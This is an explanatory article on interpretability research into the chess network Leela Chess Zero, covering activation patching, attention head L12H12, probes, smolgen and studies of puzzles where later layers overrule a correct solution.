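The first line of evidence comes from activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers used a second position that differs in one detail and in which the solution no longer works. To find it, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept candidates that lowered Leela's probability for the solution to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's. They discarded those that made the position much better for the player, because such changes often just create a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. From the rest, they chose the one that least affected the weak network's move probabilities, so that the solution fails for a reason the weak network mostly does not detect.

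They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the correct move. If p is the move's probability, then

log odds = log(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move from 50% to

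1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 13%.

A fall of 1.88 in log odds would lower a move's probability from 90% to 58%, but the size of the drop depends on the starting probability.

| Square patched in layer 10 | Average fall in log odds | A probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the third move | 1.88 | 13% |
| Strongest of 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The 61 other squares exclude the targets of the first and third moves and the square where the two positions differ. The researchers deliberately favored these squares in the comparison by using whichever one had the largest effect in each puzzle. Even so, the average effect of the third move's target was more than three times as large.

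Two of the excluded squares also had large effects, which the architecture explains. The altered square has the largest effect in early layers because it is the only square that differs in the input. The first move's target square has the largest effect in late layers because the policy head uses it to score the move. The architecture does not explain why h4 matters in the middle layers for a knight move to g6.

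The activations at h4 may represent a fact about the current board, such as whether Black guards h4, rather than the later rook move. Altering the position so that Black does guard h4 would then change those activations. But this fact matters to the knight move mainly because White wants to put a rook on h4 afterwards. The patching results are therefore good evidence that the choice of the first move depends on information relevant to the third, though they do not show that the network stores this information as a move.

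The squares of the opponent's reply do not stand out in the same way, and target squares matter much more than the squares that pieces leave. The researchers are not sure why in either case. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show almost no effect, even after the filtering. The team examined some of these and found reasonable explanations for many, but Jenner granted that readers might not find this convincing.

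### A single entry in head L12H12

If information on h4 helps Leela choose a move to g6, some part of the network must move that information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, which is head 12 in layer 12 (both numbered from zero), had a much larger average effect than any other head. Two more layers follow it.

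Attention head L12H12 has 4,096 entries, one per pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. A random entry would be the largest in about 0.02% of puzzles.

In just over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this entry to zero, with the rest of the network unchanged, cut the correct move's log odds by at least 1.5, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention entries for each position, so such a large effect from removing one is surprising.

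The timing also fits, since the third move's target square is most important around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target square becomes the most important after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

Removing the entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5 in almost 90% of the puzzles, so L12H12 is probably one of several routes, or matters only in certain positions. In puzzles where the first and second moves end on different squares, the comparison reverses, and removing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than removing the one, so the head may do something else there. These puzzles make up only 17% of the filtered set but 53% of the original set, so the description of L12H12 applies mainly to sacrifices that the opponent accepts.

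The final version of the paper repeats the intervention experiments with the value head, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. The results are similar, and patching L12H12 lowers the log odds of winning by 0.49. Another attention head, L14H3, matters more for this estimate. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent evidence because the value and policy heads share 15 layers.

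### Heads that follow a piece's moves

Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In a "knight head", for instance, a square takes most of its information from squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues identified these heads from attention patterns in random positions. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the network. Together they make up more than a fifth of all its attention heads.

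The researchers saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces and left them out. Few of the puzzles begin with a king move, so king heads are hard to study. Pawns capture differently from how they move, and separate heads seem to handle moves and captures. There are at most a handful of queen heads, and they suspect that the network combines rook and bishop heads instead.

A label like "knight head" describes an observed pattern, but the head may follow a cruder rule. *Transformer Progress* (2024), a report by Lc0's developers on a newer network, gives an example. One head seems to find the enemy pieces that can move to a given square, but in one position it picks out a knight on d4 as able to reach f6, which is a bishop's move away. The developers think that f6 encodes that both a knight and a bishop can reach it, then takes information from any knight or bishop at a knight's, bishop's or rook's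 distance, without checking that the piece and the distance match. The shortcut usually works, so a researcher looking at a few random positions could easily miss it.

Jenner and colleagues suspected that Leela uses piece-movement heads to work out the consequences of future moves. Once the rook is on h4, it attacks along that square's row and column. Rook heads connect h4 to exactly those squares, so they could carry information from h4 to the rest of the board about what a rook there would do.

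To test this, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in heads that match the piece making that move. In the example, they zeroed every entry in the 29 rook heads that carries information out of h4, except the one leading back to the rook's current square, d4. That exception let the network still evaluate the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continues past the third move, because otherwise there might be few consequences left to analyze.

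In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking a random square had little effect, as did blocking the same square in heads for other pieces. The match between piece and head makes this quite strong evidence of look-ahead, because a general disturbance around h4 would not depend on whether a rook or a knight was due to arrive there.

But rook heads also process the current board. For example, they can move information to other squares that h4 is empty and so doesn't block a rook's path. The intervention removes this along with any information about a future rook. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the heads probably have simpler functions too, and that heads without a clear piece type may also contribute to look-ahead.

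### A probe with the form of an attention head

Patching shows that the activations on the third move's target square matter, but it doesn't show whether they identify the third move. To test this, the researchers trained a probe modeled on attention head L12H12.

An attention head has two trained matrices, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. Leaving aside one further component, the head decides how much the first move's target, t₁, should take from another square y by computing

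(W_Q h(t₁)) · (W_K h(y)),

where h is the list of 768 activations at a square. This formula is bilinear, like the layers of the later maze agents. The probe has the same form but its own matrices, V and U:

P(third move ends on y) = softmax over y of [(V h(t₁)) · (U h(y)) + c],

with a learned constant c. The researchers trained U, V and c from scratch on 70% of the puzzles and tested the probe on the rest. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square from which the piece will move.

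The first probe, applied after layer 12, picked the correct target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. The paper's abstract gives 92% as the accuracy for predicting the move, but the published plot shows the accuracy for predicting the move's target square.

Jenner told Filan that the probe results alone would be "very suggestive" but hard to interpret. The interventions show that something affects the output, but connecting that effect with look-ahead takes some interpretation.

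An experiment that combined probing with intervention would have been more convincing, and the chess study has weaker evidence of this kind than the Sokoban and maze studies. Taufeeque and colleagues edited their network's plan and made the agent follow a different one, and Mini and colleagues made the mouse go to a location with no cheese. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often harms its play, but that arbitrary changes of similar size do about as much harm. The team had no result in which adding a probe direction made Leela choose a particular different move. The paper's interventions all make Leela less likely to play the right move, but they don't control what it plays instead.

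### Look-ahead or long patterns

A reader of Jenner's post proposed that Leela might recognize patterns several moves long. The network could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. With enough patterns like this, it would solve the example without stepping through the moves.

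Such a network could produce much of the evidence. To apply the pattern, it would have to check whether the rook can safely reach the h-file, and it might store the result on h4 and pass it to g6. Patching h4 would then make the network's output worse, and a probe could also learn to identify h4.

The same heads matter across thousands of puzzles with different pieces on different squares, which is the strongest evidence against a large collection of separate patterns. This suggests a shared mechanism, at least for following a piece's moves and passing the result back, though patterns could still use that mechanism. A pattern that represents the rook move to h4 and uses it to recommend the knight move would count as look-ahead under the paper's definition. The dispute is therefore about how general Leela's method is, which depends on what its layers compute as well as which squares and heads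 matter.

### Where the weights came in

Jenner and colleagues did not draw any of their conclusions from the values of Leela's trained weights. The weights, or the way the network arranges them, enter the study at six points:

| Part of the network | Role in the study |
|---|---|
| Policy head | Its structure suggested looking for future moves on their own squares |
| Input code for piece moves | The designers fixed it, so part of the geometry did not have to be learned |
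| Query and key matrices of L12H12 | Their form suggested the form of the probe |
| Copy with random weights | Served as a control for the probe |
| Fine-tuned weights | Removed the network's reliance on earlier positions |
| Smolgen | Adds to the attention scores, and the researchers set it aside |

The first two are inferred from the architecture and would hold whatever values the weights took in training. The random copy tests whether training matters but doesn't show what training produced.

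The original Leela also receives the preceding positions of the game, and its output sometimes changed a lot when the researchers altered this history, for reasons they couldn't identify. They therefore fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it a little further and so changed its weights, to play the same way without the history. The new version was as strong as the old one, and some heads they had already interpreted still seemed to do the same job. These checks concern behavior and activations, and the paper doesn't report a comparison of the weights before and after fine-tuning.

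The study came closest to reading the weights directly with the attention head L12H12. W_Q and W_K contain 24,576 weights each, and the researchers could have used them as a probe by checking how often the head's own score is highest for the third move's target. They instead trained new matrices of the same shape because L12H12 was never optimized for this prediction. The 92% therefore measures how well matrices of this shape can extract the target from the activations, not how well L12H12's own matrices do. In an appendix, the researchers say that the query and key part of the attention pattern is enough to read off the target square, but they give no separate figure for the head's own matrices. Even that figure would depend on recorded activations, because the matrices have to be applied to them.

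### Why smolgen makes attention hard to read

The attention formula above leaves out smolgen, a component that Leela's developers invented. In an ordinary transformer, the attention score between two squares comes from comparing their activations. Smolgen adds a second score that depends on the whole board. For example, the developers wanted distant squares to exchange more information in open positions than when pawns block the way.

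According to Lc0's description, smolgen first reduces each square's activations to 32 numbers and joins them into one list of 2,048. It compresses this list to 256 numbers, from which it computes another 256 for each head. These sizes vary between networks. A final matrix, shared by all the heads in all the layers, turns each head's 256 numbers into 4,096 scores, one for each pair of squares. The head adds these to its own scores before applying softmax.

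Suppose a head on g6 divides its attention between h4 and d4. The query and key matrices give h4 a score of 2 and d4 a score of 0, which alone would send 88% of the attention to h4. If smolgen adds −3 for h4 and 0 for d4, the totals are −1 and 0, and h4 gets only 27%, so someone who understood W_Q and W_K perfectly but left out smolgen would predict the wrong square.

Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the combined attention pattern, which was all their experiments required. They write that smolgen would probably make it much harder to understand how the network computes its attention. The network also rescales each square's activations within every layer, by an amount that depends on the activations themselves. This rescaling prevents the kind of exact merging of weights across layers that made the Sokoban encoder readable.

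Smolgen may be less of an obstacle for some heads than for others. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of component, which they call Geometric Attention Bias, in a network that predicts human moves. Its scores for the same square and head had an average correlation of 0.770 across different positions, compared with 0.230 for the ordinary query and key scores. The added scores seem to reflect mostly stable relations between squares, while the ordinary scores respond more to the pieces on the board.

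The piece-movement heads may be a promising place to read weights. Smolgen's final matrix amounts to a set of fixed templates, each with one value for every pair of squares. Because the squares have known meanings, a template with high values for all pairs a knight's move apart would be recognizable without running the network. Reading the templates would not show when a head uses them, though. Monroe and colleagues show a head in another Leela network whose added attention scores follow many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mainly king moves near the end.

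### What the experiments left open

Jenner and colleagues list as their first limitation that they did not work out the network's look-ahead algorithm. They identified squares that matter, a head that connects two of them, and heads that follow the moves of pieces, but not how the network finds a promising third move or decides that it is good enough to justify the first. Jenner later wrote that evidence of look-ahead had been surprisingly easy to find without understanding much about how Leela works. Jenner and colleagues also note that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly, so other networks may not look ahead.

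The researchers did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which was difficult because they had chosen puzzles with one best line. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished trial on a few positions where two first moves both lead to checkmate. When the team interfered with one of these moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, the evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. This is how a network would behave if it needed only one of the two lines to work. The team did not find an easy way to collect many such positions, so the trial never became a full experiment. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that Leela considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead.

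## Later tests of Leela's look-ahead: longer lines, alternatives and overruled solutions

Jenner and colleagues found that the effects of look-ahead in Leela depend on whether the opponent captures the piece that just moved. Cruz followed this up on the same fine-tuned network, again using patching, probes and ablation. This time, the puzzles were first sorted by the squares on which the moves end.

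Each puzzle's label has one digit per move, and moves that end on the same square share a digit. In a 112 puzzle, the opponent's reply captures the piece the player just moved, so both moves end on the same square, and the third move ends on a different one. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves end on different squares. In an 11223 puzzle, the opponent twice captures the piece the player just moved, and the fifth move ends on a new square.

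### The fifth and seventh moves

Patching the target square of the fifth move harmed Leela's choice of the first move much more in some types of puzzle than in others:

| Puzzle set | What happens around the fifth move | Effect of patching its target square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the fifth move ends elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | The third, fourth and fifth moves end on three different squares | Moderate |
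| 11233 | The player captures the piece that made the fourth move | Weak |

The effects for the third move follow the same order, strongest in 112 puzzles, weaker in 123 and weakest in 122. Cruz concludes that Leela uses similar mechanisms for both moves, wherever the pattern occurs in the line. This is some evidence against the idea that Leela relies on a large store of unrelated patterns, since nothing would make those repeat the same order two moves later. But the rule came from the same puzzles that support it, and it has exceptions. In 12334 puzzles, it predicts that the attention head L12H12 mainly carries information from the fifth move's square, but the head mainly connects the third move's square to the first's.

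The evidence is thinner for the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, counting the one about to be played. Patching its target square had a small effect in most sets of seven-move puzzles. In 1123456 puzzles, probes predicted the square only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. There were only about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and the filter for them was looser. It allowed the weak network to give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and it did not require an obvious reply. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of what the network can process.

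Probes could also find the squares of the opponent's replies, but patching those squares had no significant effect of its own. Leela may use this information indirectly or not at all.

### Different heads for different positions

Patching L12H12 in the 112 set lowered the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 33%. This was the largest effect of any head in the three-move sets. No head had a strong effect in the 122 and 123 sets. In the 111 set, where all three moves end on one square, patching L11H10 and L11H13 had the largest effects. However, ablating single entries in these two heads did little in the longer puzzles where the heads had seemed to matter, so their role is unclear.

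Another head, L12H17, matters mostly in longer lines. In 11222 and 12223 puzzles, patching it had a strong effect and patching L12H12 had hardly any. L12H12 carries more information from later moves to earlier ones when the line ends in checkmate, and L12H17 does when it does not. A third head, L13H3, plays a similar but smaller part in some five-move sets.

The separate heads for mating attacks are consistent with a network that has learned several tactical routines, each involving future moves. A single general look-ahead procedure would not obviously need them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

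None of these results came from Leela's trained weights. The "individual weights in specific attention heads" that the paper describes setting to zero are attention entries, which are activations.

### Two lines at once

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz needed positions with two plausible lines. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to give at least 70% to a single reply, and then at least 70% to a single third move. The first and third moves of the two lines had to end on four different squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

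Patching the third move's target square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. If A and B are the two first moves, interfering with the continuation of B lowers B's score, and A then gains because the probabilities must add up to 1. The result is good evidence that each first move's score depends partly on its own continuation, and that Leela processes both lines in the same run. But it could occur without any step that compares the two lines before the policy head turns scores into probabilities. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group shown.

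L12H12 seems to treat the two lines separately, connecting the third move's square to the first move's square within each line but not between lines. But in positions that Cruz built by hand to offer two different checkmates, the head also connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Leela did not always find a checkmate in these positions, which are probably unlike anything in its training.

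Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in a newer Leela network, using the features of their sparse substitute layers. For the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that most affected each move, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. It fell to 1.63% in positions where the network strongly favored one move, and rose to 13.7% where both moves started from the same square. Some separation follows from the architecture, because the policy head scores a move using only the move's start and end squares.

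### Reading a move from each layer

In most of these experiments, the correct move was already Leela's choice or close to it. Sandmann and colleagues instead looked for puzzles that Leela gets wrong and asked whether it had found the solution at an earlier layer.

They used the logit lens, which passes a network's intermediate activations to its output head. To read a move after layer 8, for example, they zeroed the contributions of all later attention and feedforward components. They kept the later rescaling of the activations, because the policy head normally receives rescaled activations, but left out the constants that rescaling normally adds. The policy head then produced a probability for every legal move. Keeping those constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

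Readouts from later layers play better chess. In a tournament among them, ratings rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. This supports treating the readouts as meaningful. Still, the policy head was never trained on these intermediate activations, and the network never chooses a move from them in ordinary play. Each readout shows what Leela would play if its remaining layers added nothing.

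Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move is the most probable one after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In one example, a queen capture on f1 leads to checkmate on the player's next move, and every other move loses:

| Read after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
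| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The capture comes out on top through layer 13, and the last layer replaces it with a retreat.

Starting from about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and using a filter like that of Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solves, so 27% of the combined set were forgotten. In both groups, Leela had to give at least 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. Forgotten puzzles also appeared in four other Leela networks.

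### Look-ahead or a lucky guess

A readout with a rating of about 1000 can pick the right move for the wrong reason. In the example above, four queen captures together have 98% of the probability after layer 0, and one of them happens to be checkmate. A puzzle also counts as forgotten if any one of many readouts gets it right, so it can easily be counted by luck.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The effect of patching the third move's target square again stood out in the middle and late layers and faded after layer 11, as in solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles where they could measure this, patching that square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. Removing the entry in L12H12 that connects the third move to the first lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten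 puzzles. In 61.6%, removing it had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 entries together.

Probes identified the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

These tests show that look-ahead is present, but the correct move could still have ranked first through a lucky guess. To test this, the researchers removed attention entries and read the move after layer 13, one layer before the end. They used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and this readout ranked the correct move first.

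| Attention entries removed | Correct move no longer on top |
|---|---|
| Third move to first in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 others in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third move to first in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

In a substantial minority of these puzzles, the intermediate solution depends on information about a later move. The researchers regard the figures as lower bounds, because that information can also travel by other routes. For the puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first, their experiments do not distinguish look-ahead through other heads from a preference for checks and captures.

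Heuristics clearly have a strong influence on which moves the intermediate layers favor. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the first readouts favor queen moves and then captures. A losing queen check ranks first after layers 9 and 10, the sacrifice after layer 11, and a quiet rook move after layer 12. The sacrifice then returns to first place and ends at 87.5%. Sandmann and colleagues place their result between studies that find learned algorithms in networks and a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

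It would be hard to tell from behavior alone whether a chess network looks ahead. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a network other than Leela to imitate moves and tested it on boards unlike those in training, partly by checking whether its moves were legal. A network that can handle such boards has learned more than a list of familiar positions. But choosing a legal move requires knowing only the rules, so this part of the test gives little evidence about whether the network looks ahead.

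### A preference for safe moves

In 87.3% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the overruled solution involves a sacrifice, and in 76.9% its first move gives check. Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues proposed that Leela has learned a general preference for safe moves, which overrides the solution in the last layers.

To measure such a preference, they borrowed formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation by hand. One formula rates the safety of the player's king, for example, and another the threats the opponent is making. If c is the value of such a formula and π(m) is the probability that a layer's readout gives to move m, the layer's preference is

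preference = sum over all legal moves m of π(m) × [c(after m) − c(now)].

Suppose a readout gives 60% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that reduces it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, readouts from early and middle layers favored moves that attacked the enemy king and made threats. Readouts from later layers shifted toward moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

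This shift is only a correlation, so the researchers tried to reverse it. For each formula, they calculated the direction in a layer's activations that would most increase the full network's preference, averaged over ordinary positions. They then added a multiple of it at all 64 squares:

h′ = h + α × N × v,

where h is the list of activations at a square, N is the average size of such lists in that layer, v is the direction scaled to length one, and α sets the strength. The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, with the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. It made Leela care less about those threats.

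With this edit, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the edit's setting on a separate collection of 10,000 puzzles. On that collection, the edit raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. Edits in random directions had a much smaller effect.

The experiment is good evidence that a preference against risk contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that the edit simply lifts an override. With the edit, Leela also solved 34.4% of the separate collection of puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so almost anything that makes Leela bolder should help. The researchers tested one version of this objection, that their formulas merely pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. The formulas that best distinguish such moves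 did tend to work better, but three of the four safety formulas worked even better than this relationship predicts.

Steering at layer 2 toward attacking the enemy king worked almost as well as the best late edit. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the improvement in log odds came in the final layer. This fits the idea that the edit weakens something that happens at the end, rather than helping Leela find the move.

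Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer Leela network. White can checkmate at once with a queen capture on h7, but the network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the queen capture rose to 91.7%. When they left the pawn in place and removed only a feature that detects the player's own pawn on that square, it rose to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to the network overestimating defensive considerations. The feature is in the first layer, so removing it is nearly the same as hiding the pawn from the network, and the second result adds little to the first. This was a single position, and the network finds 99.6% of checkmates in one move.

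### What the training target would have been

Leela's preference for safety does not seem to reflect its training target. Its policy head was trained to match how often a tree search visited each move, so the preference would have fit the target if the searches had also favored the quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings used to generate the training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

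When nearly all the visits go to one move, the training loss is close to −log p, where p is the probability Leela gives that move. In the example with the queen capture, the loss would be about 0.12 for the readout after layer 12 and 2.85 for the final output. Training on that position would therefore have pushed Leela strongly toward the capture. The researchers think these positions most likely never occurred in training, and that Leela applied a preference to them that works well in ordinary games.

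That preference is useful overall. The last layer raises the tournament rating by about 600 points, and without it Leela solves only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network gets right. The complete engine also corrects most of the mistakes through tree search, solving 97.8% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to 800 positions.

Leela's estimate of the result complicates the claim that it solves a puzzle internally and then outputs the wrong answer. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move above the one after Leela's own choice, but it evaluates each of those positions with the move already played. In the puzzle position itself, it gives an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. In the queen example, it gives 1.4% before the capture and 99.8% after it. The middle layers contain information about the winning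 line, but by the end of the network neither the move choice nor the estimate of the result reflects it.

### A mechanism that does not decide the move

In the queen example, removing the entry in L12H12 lowers the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log odds, which is a large effect for a single attention entry. But Leela plays a losing queen retreat with or without the entry. An intervention can therefore show that a mechanism affects the output without showing that it ever decides the move. Jenner and colleagues could not have noticed this, because they studied only puzzles that Leela solves.

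The same would be true if researchers had worked out from the trained weights exactly how L12H12 finds the third move and passes it to the first move's square. Their account of look-ahead would hold for every position, but it would still predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles, because other parts of the network add to the same scores.

A complete account of the weights would have to include the override, since the weights and the position together determine the output. The last feedforward layer is probably the place to start. After the last attention step, 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles still have the correct move ranked first, so in most cases the final change happens in that layer. It has 1,024 hidden units and about 1.6 million weights. It processes each square separately, so it can change a move's score only through that move's start and end squares, using information that attention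 has already brought there.

Each hidden unit adds a fixed list of numbers to a square's activations, scaled by an amount that depends on the position. The list comes from the weights, so one could pass it through the policy head to estimate which moves it helps or harms. But the policy head contains a nonlinear step and multiplies the results for two squares, so a unit's effect would still vary with the rest of the board. Someone reading the weights might notice units that work against sacrifices without being able to tell when they outweigh the signal for a checkmate. That depends on how strong both signals are in a given position, much as the Sokoban network's longest routes depended on how far its signals had faded.

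Sandmann and colleagues say they have no precise mechanistic description of how the network implements the preference for safety. Their steering direction depends on the weights of the later layers, but it combines them into one direction averaged over many positions, so it does not identify the responsible units. A next step would be to remove the hidden units of the last feedforward layer one at a time in forgotten puzzles. If a few units accounted for most of the lost solutions, there would be few enough weights to read.
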